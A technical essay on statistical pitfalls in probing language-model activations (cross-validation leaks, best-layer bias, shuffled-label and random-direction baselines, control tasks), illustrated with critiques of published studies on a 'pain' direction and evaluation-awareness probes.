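### Leaks through similar sentences

Cross-validation requires the left-out sentences to be independent of the training sentences, but in sentence data sets they often are not. Suppose the 200 sentences are 100 pairs of paraphrases, the noise within each pair correlates at 0.9 in every coordinate, and each pair gets its label from a coin flip. After a random split, about four in five left-out sentences have their paraphrase in the training folds. The paraphrase makes up one-eightieth of its class average, but in 4,096 dimensions that puts the left-out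 sentence about 3.5 standard deviations on the correct side. The probe classifies the remaining fifth at chance, so its cross-validated accuracy on these random labels is about 90 per cent. In 50 dimensions the accuracy is 62 per cent.

If the two members of each pair have opposite labels, as when a data set contains the same question with a right and a wrong answer, the leak has the opposite effect. The member in the training folds pulls the left-out one to the wrong side, and in 4,096 dimensions accuracy on meaningless labels falls to about 10 per cent. A weaker version of this occurs in any data set that balances true and false statements within each topic. If a topic has five true and five false statements, and the random split puts four of the true ones and three of the false ones into training, one true and two false statements are left out. A probe that has learned to associate the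 topic with truth will get most of them wrong.

The remedy is to keep all the sentences from one question, template or topic in the same fold. For brain scans, Varoquaux and colleagues similarly recommend leaving out whole recording sessions or whole subjects. They point out that predicting a new session is harder than predicting the rest of a session partly used for training, but is a better test of whether the classifier has found something stable across sessions. Grouping by template therefore estimates performance on new templates of the same general kind, whereas random folds estimate it on more sentences from the same templates.

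### Leaks through the choice of layer

Five-fold cross-validation at each of 32 layers gives a fair score for each layer, but the best of the 32 scores is too high. With 100 sentences per class and no information about the concept in any layer, the AUROC at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04. The largest of 32 independent draws is on average 2.07 standard errors above the centre, so the best layer would show an AUROC of about 0.585. Biau gives the shift for the best of L independent candidates as roughly √(2 log L) standard errors, but this approximation is for large L, and at L = 32 it gives 2.63, which is too high. The layers of a real model are far from independent, because each one adds a little to the output of the one before, so the true inflation is smaller than 2.07 standard errors.

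Nested cross-validation removes the bias from choosing a layer and scoring it on the same sentences. The researcher sets aside an outer fold of 40 sentences and uses an inner cross-validation on the other 160 to choose the layer, then builds the direction at that layer from all 160 and scores the 40. With 32 layers and five folds at both levels, this requires building 805 directions, which takes little computing for a difference of means because the model processes each sentence only once. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the nested score estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure of choosing a layer and building a direction there.

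Choosing the layer in advance, for example by taking it from an earlier study of the same model, avoids the problem altogether. Varoquaux and colleagues found that sensible default settings could do better than tuning by nested cross-validation, especially for classifiers that give weight to every coordinate. The difference of means is one such classifier, but they tuned penalties on the weights, not the choice of layer.

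Repeated use can also make a held-out set less reliable. Biau shows that an independent sample removes the selection bias from a search, but notes that the sample can lose its independence if analysts keep checking it and choose their next analysis based on the results. For example, a team that revises its control sentences until the held-out AUROC looks good has used the held-out sentences to design the data set.

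### Error bars for a few hundred sentences

Even a fair held-out score is uncertain when it comes from a few hundred sentences. The approximate 95 per cent margins of error in the table assume that the direction is fixed and the sentences are independent.

| Sentences in total | Margin on an accuracy of 80% | Margin on an AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±0.06 |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | ±0.04 |
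| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±0.03 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±0.02 |

With 200 sentences, probes with 80 and 84 per cent accuracy are hard to tell apart, although the comparison is more precise if both are tested on the same sentences.

These margins are a minimum. If the 200 sentences come from 20 templates, and whether the probe gets one sentence right correlates at 0.3 with whether it gets another from the same template right, the data set provides only about as much information as 54 independent sentences. The margin at 80 per cent then grows to about 11 points. Varoquaux and colleagues found typical confidence intervals of 10 per cent when testing cross-validation on a range of brain-imaging data sets. Part of the reason is that the folds are not separate experiments. Each sentence is in the training set for four of the five folds, so an unusual sentence can affect all four scores. Dividing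 the standard deviation of the five fold scores by √5 can therefore give an error bar that is too small.

Varoquaux and colleagues recommend leaving out 10 to 20 per cent of the data at a time and repeating the random split many times. This averages out variation due to the choice of split, but not variation due to having written these 200 sentences rather than another 200.

### An effect size without the bias

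Researchers can also compute an effect size from the same left-out scores. They scale each fold's direction to length 1, subtract the mean score of one left-out class from that of the other, keep the sign, and average these gaps over the folds. Dividing the average by the spread within the left-out classes, pooled over the folds, gives a held-out d. When the labels are meaningless, the gap is as likely to be negative as positive, so its expected value is zero. In the running example with five folds, the held-out d is about 1.75 for D = 50 and 0.39 for D = 4,096. With 100 sentences per class, the standard error is about 0.15, so even the smaller value would usually be distinguishable from zero.

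The held-out d measures the separation along a direction that may be badly wrong, not the full distance between the classes. In 4,096 dimensions the true separation is still 2, but a direction built from 80 sentences per class captures only a fifth of it. The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, one of the measures Walther and colleagues (2016) studied for brain imaging, estimates the true separation itself.

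The idea is easiest to see with two halves of the data. Let u be the difference between the class averages in one half and v the difference in the other. The ordinary squared distance multiplies a difference by itself, so every accidental gap contributes its square, which is always positive. The cross-validated version is

squared distance = u · Σ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, as in linear discriminant analysis. Both u and v consist of the true difference plus an accident, but the two accidents come from different sentences. Their products are positive as often as negative and average zero, which leaves the true squared distance Δ². With five folds, the researcher multiplies the difference in each fold by the difference in the other four and averages the results.

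The table compares the measures in the running example, where Σ has no effect because the noise is spherical. The ± figures are one standard deviation.

| | Coin-flip labels, D = 50 | True separation 2, D = 50 | Coin-flip labels, D = 4,096 | True separation 2, D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample squared distance | 1.0 | 5.0 | 81.9 | 85.9 |
| Cross-validated squared distance | 0 ± 0.2 | 4 ± 0.6 | 0 ± 2.0 | 4 ± 2.1 |
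| Held-out d | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.39 |

The cross-validated distance has the right expected value in all four columns, whatever the dimension. It is negative about half the time when the classes do not differ, and replacing the negative values with zero brings the bias back. Cross-validation also adds noise. In 4,096 dimensions, an estimate of 4 with a standard deviation of 2.1 is slightly less than two standard deviations from zero.

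On real activations the researcher also has to estimate Σ, and 200 sentences are too few to determine the inverse of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The usual solution is to shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix. A poor estimate changes the units of the distance and makes it noisier, but the expected distance is still zero when the classes do not differ, provided that the estimate comes from the training folds.

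Only an ideal direction would achieve 84.1 per cent accuracy at a distance of 2. With 100 sentences per class in 4,096 dimensions, the researcher can show that the classes probably differ, but can't find a direction that sorts them well.

### Scores below chance

Cross-validation can also give results that look impossible, such as 0% accuracy on two classes of equal size, where guessing would average 50%. Suppose class A has points at 1 and 4 on a line and class B has points at 2 and 3, so both classes have a mean of 2.5. A nearest-mean classifier assigns each point to the class whose mean is closer. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one point at a time and computes the means from the other three. Holding out a point moves its own class's mean away from it, so the other class's mean is closer and the classifier gets all four points wrong.

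| Left-out point | Its class | Mean of A | Mean of B | Nearer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2.5 | B |
| 4 | A | 1 | 2.5 | B |
| 2 | B | 2.5 | 3 | A |
| 3 | B | 2.5 | 2 | A |

The classifier gets all four wrong. Removing a point from its class moves that class's mean away from the point, while the other class's mean doesn't change. With n points per class, the left-out point is then n/(n − 1) times as far from its own class mean as before. So whenever two classes have exactly equal means, leave-one-out accuracy with this classifier is 0 per cent, for any number of points in any number of dimensions.

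Samples almost never have exactly equal means, and the effect is modest on average. When both classes come from the same normal distribution, leave-one-out accuracy averages about 44 per cent with two points per class in one dimension, and 49 per cent with 100 points per class in 4,096 dimensions. But the errors tend to occur together, so accuracy on a single data set can be far below 50 per cent if the class means happen to be close, and is above 50 per cent if they happen to be far apart.

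Leave-one-out accuracy can also be 0 per cent for a reason unrelated to geometry. If a probe has learned nothing and always predicts the more common class in its training set, then leaving one sentence out of a balanced data set makes that sentence's class the rarer one, so the prediction is always wrong. A logistic regression with a very strong penalty on its weights behaves like this. Using folds that contain equal numbers of both classes prevents the problem. Varoquaux and colleagues advise against leave-one-out partly because each test set contains only one class, and partly because its estimates are unstable.

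Larger folds do not always help. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) describes a brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The signal depends only on trial order, and is 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second. To cancel the effect of order, the experimenters present A first in two runs and B first in the other two. A then has the values 10, 10, 20, 20 and B has 20, 20, 10, 10. The means and variances are equal, so a t-test finds no difference.

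Leaving out the first run leaves A with 10, 20, 20 and B with 20, 10, 10, so the training means are 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B. The classifier learns that A is the higher class. In the left-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens when any other run is left out, because removing a run shifts the difference between the training means in the opposite direction to the difference in that run. The cross-validated accuracy is therefore 0 per cent. Görgen and colleagues note that adding more runs or subjects does not fix this, although many more data points within each run would.

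The same thing can happen when researchers group sentences by topic, as advised. Suppose true statements are longer than false ones in half of the topics and shorter in the other half, and length strongly affects the activations. Length is balanced over the whole data set, but whenever researchers leave out a topic, most of the remaining topics have the opposite relationship between length and truth. Balancing length within each topic avoids the problem.

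Görgen and colleagues also point out that a linear classifier can detect a difference in variance between classes with equal means. Suppose classes A and B both have a true mean of 0, but A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has 5. The sample mean of B tends to be further from 0, so the midpoint between the two sample means usually lies on the same side of 0 as B's sample mean, and most of A falls on the correct side of the midpoint. With 10 sentences per class, nearest-mean classification gets about 57 per cent of new sentences right, and with 100 per class about 53 per cent. Comparing varied, natural sentences about pain with controls from a single template could produce such a difference in variance.

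To find these problems, they propose running exactly the same analysis on data other than the activations: the design variables, measurements that might be confounds, and simulated data with no effect. For a probing study, this means using the same folds and the same classifier on sentence length alone, or on the position of the correct answer. Accuracy far from 50 per cent in either direction is a warning. A t-test on sentence length would have missed the problem in the four-run example because it is a different analysis.

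### The Pain Axis study

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open-weight models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Thirteen were base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, and twelve were instruction-tuned. They define pain broadly enough to include grief and humiliation, but treat it as distinct from fear, sadness and negative feeling in general.

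The core data set has 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological (such as loss), social (such as exclusion), moral injury (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure). The other five are controls that each share a property with pain: fear, negative emotions such as anger, bad states of the world, painless bodily sensations such as the feel of a weighted blanket, and neutral statements. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote the set in two versions. S1 follows a template in which only one or two key words change between categories, and S2 uses natural wording. In the main analyses, they ended every sentence with "I feel:" and read the activation at the final token.

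The direction is the average of the pain sentences minus the average of the controls. Tagliabue and colleagues then denoised it by removing the principal components that account for half of the variance among the control sentences. They chose a layer for each model and each version by five-fold cross-validation on AUROC and built the final vector at that layer from all 200 sentences.

| Sentence set | Final vector, on the sentences that built it | Five-fold, on left-out sentences |
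|---|---|---|
| S2, natural wording | 0.93–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 (median 0.98) |
| S1, template | 0.87–0.98 | 0.85–0.94 |

Each range covers the 25 models. Tagliabue and colleagues quote the first column in their summary of findings. The second is in a footnote to the third version of the paper, where they answer the objection that they had scored the vector on the same sentences used to fit it. They call the two columns nearly identical and conclude that the separation is not an artefact of fitting.

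For S2 this is fair. The lowest in-sample AUROC, 0.93, corresponds to a d of 2.09, and the lowest held-out AUROC, 0.91, to a d of 1.90. For S1 it is somewhat generous, because the highest values, 0.98 in-sample and 0.94 held-out, correspond to 2.90 and 2.20. AUROC, like accuracy, compresses differences near its ceiling. The S1 range also averages over first-person and third-person sentences. For first-person sentences alone, the held-out range is 0.82 to 0.94.

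All these gaps are small, though, compared with the inflation in the coin-flip example. If the sentences had varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, with a true separation of 2.9, the in-sample AUROC would have been 1.00 and the five-fold AUROC about 0.71. Working backwards from the ends of the ranges with the spherical formulas gives an effective dimension between about 10 and 100. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the highest in-sample and held-out scores may belong to different models, and because the formulas are approximate when the variances are unequal. But it explains the small gaps, since with 100 sentences per class, even 90 effective dimensions add little to a true separation of 2 or 3.

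The shared ending probably contributes. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", so the final-token activations can't cluster by last word the way they did for Marks and Tegmark. The model is also about to predict a feeling, so many of the differences between sentences may matter little at that point.

Denoising is a less likely reason. Removing the axes with the most variance spreads the remaining variance more evenly, which raises the effective dimension. In the example of ten axes, one with variance 9 and nine with variance 1, the top axis holds half of the variance. Removing it raises the effective dimension from 3.6 to 9, and raises the d that 100 coin-flip sentences per class would produce from 0.27 to 0.42. Denoising may well give a cleaner pain direction, but it does not protect against in-sample inflation. It also uses the labels, because the components come from the control sentences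 alone, so it should be recomputed within each fold. Tagliabue and colleagues do not state whether they did this.

### Was the layer the best of many?

Tagliabue and colleagues write that they chose the layer on held-out folds, so that no sentence contributed both to choosing the layer and to scoring it. That would be true of nested cross-validation, but they describe no inner loop, only one layer for each model and version and a five-fold held-out estimate at that layer. If they picked the layer with the best five-fold AUROC, all 200 sentences helped to choose it, and the reported AUROC is the highest of any layer they compared.

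Scores for the other layers are unpublished, so the size of the bias from choosing the best layer is unknown, but it is at most about two to two and a half standard errors. That is how much the choice would add in models with 26 to 80 layers if all the layers of a model were equally good and their errors were independent.

| True AUROC at every layer | Standard error with 100 sentences per class | Average AUROC of the best of 26 layers | Average AUROC of the best of 80 layers |
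|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.96 | 0.012 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Real layers are highly correlated, so these figures overstate the effect. The choice of layer could account for up to 0.05 of the S1 scores and perhaps 0.02 or 0.03 of a typical S2 score. It could not raise a model with no separation to an AUROC of 0.85, the lowest held-out figure in the main comparison. The objection is therefore valid only for the second decimal place of the scores, and Tagliabue and colleagues could settle it by running nested selection on the activations they already have.

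Tagliabue and colleagues do not report grouping sentences by template or category when they made the folds. In S1, pain sentences and controls from different categories share a frame, so leaving out a pain sentence leaves slightly more controls than pain sentences with that frame in the training folds. As with the pairs that have opposite labels, this would lower the held-out score, and it may be part of the reason S1 loses more than S2. Grouping by category would be a harder test. Building a direction from four kinds of pain and scoring it on the fifth would show whether the five have something in common, whereas random folds include about 16 of the 20 sentences from every category in the training data.

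The agreement of 25 models reduces doubt about whether the result depends on the model, but not about whether it depends on the sentences. All 25 processed the same 200 sentences, so any accidental difference between the pain sentences and the controls was present in every model's input. Word vectors used without a language model also separate the two sets, though less well.

In every model Tagliabue and colleagues tested, both pain vectors also separated the pain sentences from control sentences that were not used to build the vectors, 200 about intense positive experiences and 200 about everyday matters. This comparison is partly held out, because the pain sentences were used to build the vectors. In the spherical model, each class contributes half of the accidental gap, so reusing the pain sentences keeps half of it.

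A test on 100 "numb" sentences, which describe an injury but state that the person feels no pain, was more informative. Measured in standard deviations from the mean of the core sentences, the pain sentences scored between about +0.7 and +0.9 on the S2 vector, and the numb sentences between −0.4 and +0.3. The numb sentences scored below the pain sentences in every model, but above all the other controls. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction responds partly to injury, and treat this as a minor confound. The high cross-validated AUROC on the core set could not have revealed it, because none of the five control categories contains an injury without pain.

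## Random directions and shuffled labels as baselines

An AUROC of 0.85 on held-out sentences is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but something other than the concept could produce it. In some data sets, the two classes differ so much that a random direction separates them fairly well. Picking the best of many layers can also produce a good score from noise. Researchers use random directions and shuffled labels as baselines to estimate how much of a score these effects could explain.

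The random-direction baseline projects the sentences onto directions drawn at random, without using the sentences or their labels. It measures how well an arbitrary projection separates the classes. The shuffled-label baseline permutes the class labels and reruns the whole procedure, including the step that builds the direction. It measures how high the procedure scores when the labels mean nothing. The two baselines can give very different scores because a direction built from shuffled labels still adapts to its training sentences, while a random direction does not.

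### Why random directions average 0.5

Projecting onto −v instead of v changes the sign of every score and reverses the order of the sentences, so AUROC(−v) = 1 − AUROC(v). A random draw is as likely to produce −v as v, so the average AUROC over random directions is exactly 0.5 for any data set, layer or model. This is true even if the two classes lie so far apart that almost every direction separates them completely, because about half of the directions then have an AUROC of 1 and about half have an AUROC of 0.

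The spread of the individual AUROCs around 0.5 is therefore informative, but their average is not. Some researchers instead report the average distance from 0.5, which amounts to counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. This is called folding.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used random directions as a baseline when studying whether six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters represent being tested. For each model, they built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an evaluation. They then scored 100 real user requests and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark along that direction. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. They concluded that the separation is specific to their direction rather than a generic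 property of the activations.

Random directions would average an AUROC near 0.5 whatever the activations were like, so the argument depends on the spread, which they describe as tightly concentrated around 0.5 over ten repeats. If that is the spread of single directions, an arbitrary direction would rarely reach 0.7 and the conclusion follows. But their formula for the random seeds numbers the directions within each repeat, so each repeat may average several directions. Averaging would narrow the spread even if single directions often fell far from 0.5. A clearer figure would be the share of single random directions with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3. Low values count too, because Heidari and colleagues treat an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers of one model as real separation with the sign reversed.

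### How far from 0.5 a random direction gets

In the running example, a direction at angle θ to the line between the class means has a true separation of Δ cos θ. For a random direction, cos θ is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its D coordinates add up to 1 and are equally large on average, so each averages 1/D. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore 1/√D, and

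typical random-direction d = Δ/√D.

With Δ = 2, the typical d along a random direction, Δ/√D, is 0.28 for D = 50 and 0.03 for D = 4,096. The corresponding folded AUROCs are 0.58 and 0.51. These values assume an unlimited number of sentences. With n = 100 sentences per class, chance adds 2/n to d², so the measured d is typically √(Δ²/D + 2/n), or 0.32 for D = 50 and 0.14 for D = 4,096.

| Cohen's d with 100 sentences per class, Δ = 2 | D = 50 | D = 4,096 |
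|---|---|---|
| Random direction, typical size | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Shuffled labels, in-sample | 1.0 | 9.05 |
| Real labels, in-sample | 2.24 | 9.27 |
| Shuffled labels, five-fold | 0 ± 0.20 | 0 ± 0.20 |
| Real labels, five-fold | 1.75 | 0.39 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the in-sample d of 9.27 is more than 60 times that of a typical random direction. This ratio is little evidence for the concept, because coin-flip labels would produce almost the same one. On pure noise, the fitted direction has an in-sample d of √(2D/n) and a random direction typically has √(2/n), so fitting alone multiplies d by √D, which is 64 here. Drawing more random directions doesn't help, since even the best of 1,000 would have a d of about 0.46.

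Shuffled labels are the fair baseline because a direction fitted to them can fit chance patterns just as one fitted to the real labels can. In 4,096 dimensions, the in-sample d is barely higher for the real labels than for shuffled ones, so it is no evidence for the concept. In 50 dimensions, d is 2.24 for the real labels and 1.0 for shuffled ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the concept is clearly present.

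Fitting does not inflate a held-out score, so a researcher can compare it with either baseline. Shuffling labels is better here too, because it gives a realistic error bar. The standard error of 0.15 given earlier for the five-fold d treats the left-out scores as independent, but rerunning the procedure on shuffled labels gives a standard deviation of about 0.20. The held-out d of 0.39 is therefore only about two standard deviations above zero.

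### How to shuffle

A shuffled run has to repeat every step that used the labels. If the researcher chose the layer by its score, they must choose the best layer again for each shuffle. If they used only the control sentences for denoising, they must redo it with the sentences labeled as controls in that shuffle.

Shuffling also has to preserve how the labels are grouped in the real data. For pairs that share a question, a shuffled run swaps or keeps the two labels within each pair. If each template has a single label, it permutes the labels across templates. Suppose 200 sentences come from 20 single-label templates of ten, and sentences from the same template correlate at 0.3 in every coordinate. The chance gap between the class averages then has 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times the variance it would have with independent sentences. With D = 50, meaningless labels that follow the templates produce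 an in-sample d of about 1.9. Shuffling the labels sentence by sentence ignores the templates and gives 1.0, a baseline that is too low and makes the real score look better than it is.

The p-value is the share of runs that score at least as high as the real labels, with the real run included in the count:

p = (1 + shuffled runs scoring at least as high) / (1 + shuffled runs).

With 200 shuffled runs, p can't fall below 0.005. Hollowell (2026) used 5,000 shuffles in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Following a study of Anthropic's Claude, he built directions for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The main axis of variation among these directions correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. None of the shuffled ratings matched this correlation, so p ≈ 0.0002.

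Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the sentences, including length, topic and format. Beating the shuffled baseline therefore shows that the classes differ in some way that the activations reflect, but that difference may not be the concept.

### Data sets on which any direction works

The formula Δ/√D assumes spherical noise. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives a version for unequal variances. Let δ be the difference between the class means and tr(Σ) the variance within the classes, summed over all coordinates. Along a random direction, the squared gap averages |δ|² divided by the number of coordinates, and the variance averages tr(Σ) divided by the same number. The number cancels, leaving

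typical random-direction d² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ).

For spherical noise, this ratio is Δ²/D, as before. It can be much larger when the classes differ along the axes with the most variance, because |δ|² is then large relative to the total variance.

Noël tested the formula on evaluation prompts and prompts from real users. It predicted an average folded AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and he measured 0.599. He treats the formula as an order-of-magnitude account because the ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 between models, while the measured AUROC varied only from 0.593 to 0.605. If the unfolded AUROCs were roughly normal, a folded average of 0.599 would imply that they had a standard deviation of about 0.12, and about one random direction in ten would score above 0.7 or below 0.3.

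For classes with equal covariance, the ratio |δ|²/tr(Σ) is twice the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai found to correlate with steerability. So a high random-direction score isn't necessarily evidence against the concept. It means the difference between the classes is large compared with the other variation in the activations, which happens when a concept is prominent and also when the classes differ in format.

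*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) re-analysed contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels, and found that it did better than random linear probes, but not by a huge margin. On some easy data sets, the random probes averaged 75 per cent accuracy. Because a random draw is as likely to give −v as v, that average is possible only if each probe gets credit for the better of its two signs. This is a natural convention for a method without labels, which doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Accuracy scored this way can't fall below 50 per cent, so the 50 per cent expected from guessing is the wrong baseline.

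With spherical noise in 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction would reach 75 per cent accuracy (a d of 1.35) only if the class means were 86 standard deviations apart. A more plausible explanation for such accuracy is that the variance differs greatly between directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied two small Qwen models and found that a single axis held more than 99 per cent of the variance of neutral text at the layers they used, an effective dimension of at most 1.02. In that case, the score along most random directions is roughly the position on that axis multiplied by a constant. If the two classes had a d of 1.35 along that axis, most random directions would have a d close to +1.35 or −1.35.

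Khan and colleagues also show that random features can be informative after fitting. They projected texts onto random seven-dimensional subspaces and trained logistic regression probes on the projections to tell positive from negative sentiment. On average, these subspaces contained 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the squared length of the sentiment direction, but the probes had AUROCs of 0.675 to 0.753 on test data. Probes given the scores along eight emotion directions reached 0.868 to 0.961. The emotion directions are clearly better, but comparing them with 0.5 would include separation that random directions also provide. This baseline is intermediate between the two main ones because the directions are random but the probe's weights come from real labels. The symmetry argument therefore doesn't hold, and the average AUROC can be far above 0.5.

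The symmetry argument also fails for statistics other than AUROC, so their chance level has to be measured. Hollowell found the token on which each of his emotion directions scored highest in 25.1 million tokens of ordinary text. For 51.5 per cent of the directions, that token had no emotional content (it was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the"). The same was true of 66.0 per cent of 200 random directions. Without that baseline, the 51.5 per cent would look like evidence against the emotion directions.

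The gap of 14.5 points would be nearly three standard errors if the directions were independent, but eight of the ten directions in the joy family peaked on the same token in the same document, so the evidence is weaker than that. Hollowell also removed the main axes of variation in neutral text from the emotion directions. If the random directions did not get the same treatment, that could account for part of the gap.

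### What a baseline should match

Researchers often describe their random directions as matched to the real one, but directions can match in several respects, some of which are irrelevant to a projection score.

A random direction can be given the same length as the direction being tested. Length affects neither d nor AUROC, so matching it matters only for interventions such as steering, where it sets the size of the change to the activations.

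A researcher can draw random directions from a normal distribution with the covariance of the activations, Σ, rather than uniformly, so that they favour the axes with high variance. The typical squared d is then about δᵀΣδ / tr(Σ²), where δ is the difference between the class means. If ten axes have variance 9, ninety have variance 1, and the class means are 2 apart, the typical d is about 0.2 when the means differ along a high-variance axis and about 0.07 when they differ along a low-variance axis.

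| Axis along which the classes differ | Typical d, directions drawn evenly | Typical d, directions with matched covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 9 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Variance 1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Matching the covariance raises the baseline when the classes differ along a high-variance axis and lowers it otherwise.

Random directions with matched covariance and directions from shuffled labels are closely related baselines. When the labels are shuffled, the difference between the two class means is due to chance, and its covariance is 2Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and n is the number of sentences per class. Apart from its length, this difference therefore behaves like a random direction drawn with covariance Σ. The two baselines give the same distribution of scores on new sentences. They differ on the training sentences because only the shuffled-label direction was fitted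 to the shuffled labels of those sentences.

There is no such shortcut for other estimators, such as logistic regression or a difference of means with denoising. Running the same estimator on permuted labels automatically gives the baseline the right covariance and amount of fitting, and reproduces any quirks of the software.

### Control tasks

Shuffling every label independently does not test whether a probe's held-out score depends on memorisation. The shuffled test labels are unrelated to the training labels, so the probe scores close to chance however well it memorises. A probe can therefore pass this check even if its score on the real labels comes from memorised details that recur in the test set.

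Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks as a baseline for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict grammatical properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In a control task, each word type gets a random output and keeps it wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is randomly tagged "verb", it has that tag in both the training and test text. The model's representations can't contain the random assignment, so the probe has to learn it by recognising words. They call a probe selective if it has high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control task, and they measure selectivity as the difference.

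Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence, and found that popular probes were not selective. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe's complexity by switching off random units during training, did not make multi-layer probes more selective, but other forms of regularisation did. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were substantially more selective, so these results do not settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

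For a data set of 200 sentences about pain, the equivalent control task is to assign random labels to templates, topics or key words, give each sentence its group's label, and run the cross-validation with the same folds. The paraphrase example in the previous section is such a task, with a control accuracy of about 90 per cent in 4,096 dimensions. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on the real labels would have a selectivity of 5 points. Grouping the folds by pair would bring the control accuracy back to about 50 per cent and make the accuracy on the real labels easier to interpret.

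### Taking the best layer raises the baseline

Many studies report only the best layer, so their baseline must also be the best score across all layers. Folding the AUROC, which replaces any score below 0.5 with one minus that score, raises the baseline further because deviations in either direction count. Suppose a test set has 200 sentences per class and the direction carries no information at any layer. The AUROC at one layer then has a standard error of 0.029. With 32 independent layers, the largest distance from 0.5 averages about 2.35 standard errors, so the reported score would average about 0.57.

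A model's layers are highly correlated, and so are the directions built at them. Drawing a new random direction at every layer therefore gives the baseline more independent chances at a high score than the real direction has, which makes the baseline too high.

Noël tried to correct for this by making his random directions as smooth across layers as the real ones. He drew each layer's direction as a mixture of the previous layer's direction and new noise, and set the correlation between neighbouring layers to 0.89, the value he measured in the real directions. The random directions were still not smooth enough, because their correlation decayed faster over longer distances. Among seven of the models he studied, six scored below the smoothness-matched baseline and three scored below the shuffled-label baseline. Noël uses the shuffled-label baseline as his main one, because a baseline that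 is too high makes it too easy to declare that a direction has failed.

Choosing the best layer can by itself account for a considerable part of a published probe score. In 2025, Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported that, across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters, probes for evaluation awareness score higher in larger models. Noël estimated how high the best layer would score without any real signal, treating the models as having between 4 and 44.5 independent layers. At the median, this chance score was 30 per cent of the reported score. But it hardly grew with model size, so subtracting it only lowered the correlation between score and size from 0.600 to 0.561, and the conclusion held.

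Heidari and colleagues also took a maximum when they tested whether the probe's score for a prompt predicts how strongly the model's answer mentions being tested. For each model, they reported the largest rank correlation at any layer. As a baseline, they drew one random direction per layer, repeated this ten times, and reported the maximum. The real direction's peak was higher than the baseline in only two of the six models (0.188 against 0.134, and 0.159 against 0.124).

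This baseline is deliberately strict. If the 36 layers were independent, the real direction would have 36 chances at a large correlation and the ten random directions would have 360, so by chance alone their largest correlations would average about 2.4 and 3.1 standard errors. The four models that fail to beat the baseline may still have a weak link between the probe and the answers. Its strictness also makes the two models that beat it more noteworthy, though the evidence from six models is still weak. A fairer design would compare the real direction's peak with each random direction's peak separately and report its rank among them.

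### Shuffled labels against published evaluation-awareness scores

Noël mainly used the shuffled-label baseline to check scores that Archit Manek had published earlier in 2026 for Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Manek built a direction for evaluation awareness from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped, by averaging the difference in activations between the versions. He applied it without further training to a separate set of 400 prompts, a mix of tests and real user requests. The reported score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.211 means an AUROC of 0.711 or 0.289.

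Since the direction comes from different prompts than the ones it scores, the score has none of the in-sample inflation described earlier. It can still be high if many directions separate the classes easily, and reporting only the best layer's score can also raise it.

For the baseline, Noël kept Manek's questions, averaging and layer rule and changed only the labels. He multiplied each of the 204 differences by +1 or −1 at random before averaging them:

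d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with sᵢ = +1 or −1,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations for question i. This preserves the pairing, which an ordinary shuffle would have broken. He repeated it 200 times per model. Manek's released code contains two ways of presenting the questions to the model, one with a system prompt and one within the user's message, and no record of which he used for the published scores. Noël ran both, which gave eight comparisons.

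The directions with meaningless labels scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores, and exceeded them in two of the eight comparisons. The results for the smallest and largest models illustrate this range.

| Model | Published score | Shuffled-label score, lower of the two presentations | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.211 | 0.148 (70%) | 0.206 (98%) |
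| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.190 | 0.203 (107%) | 0.220 (116%) |

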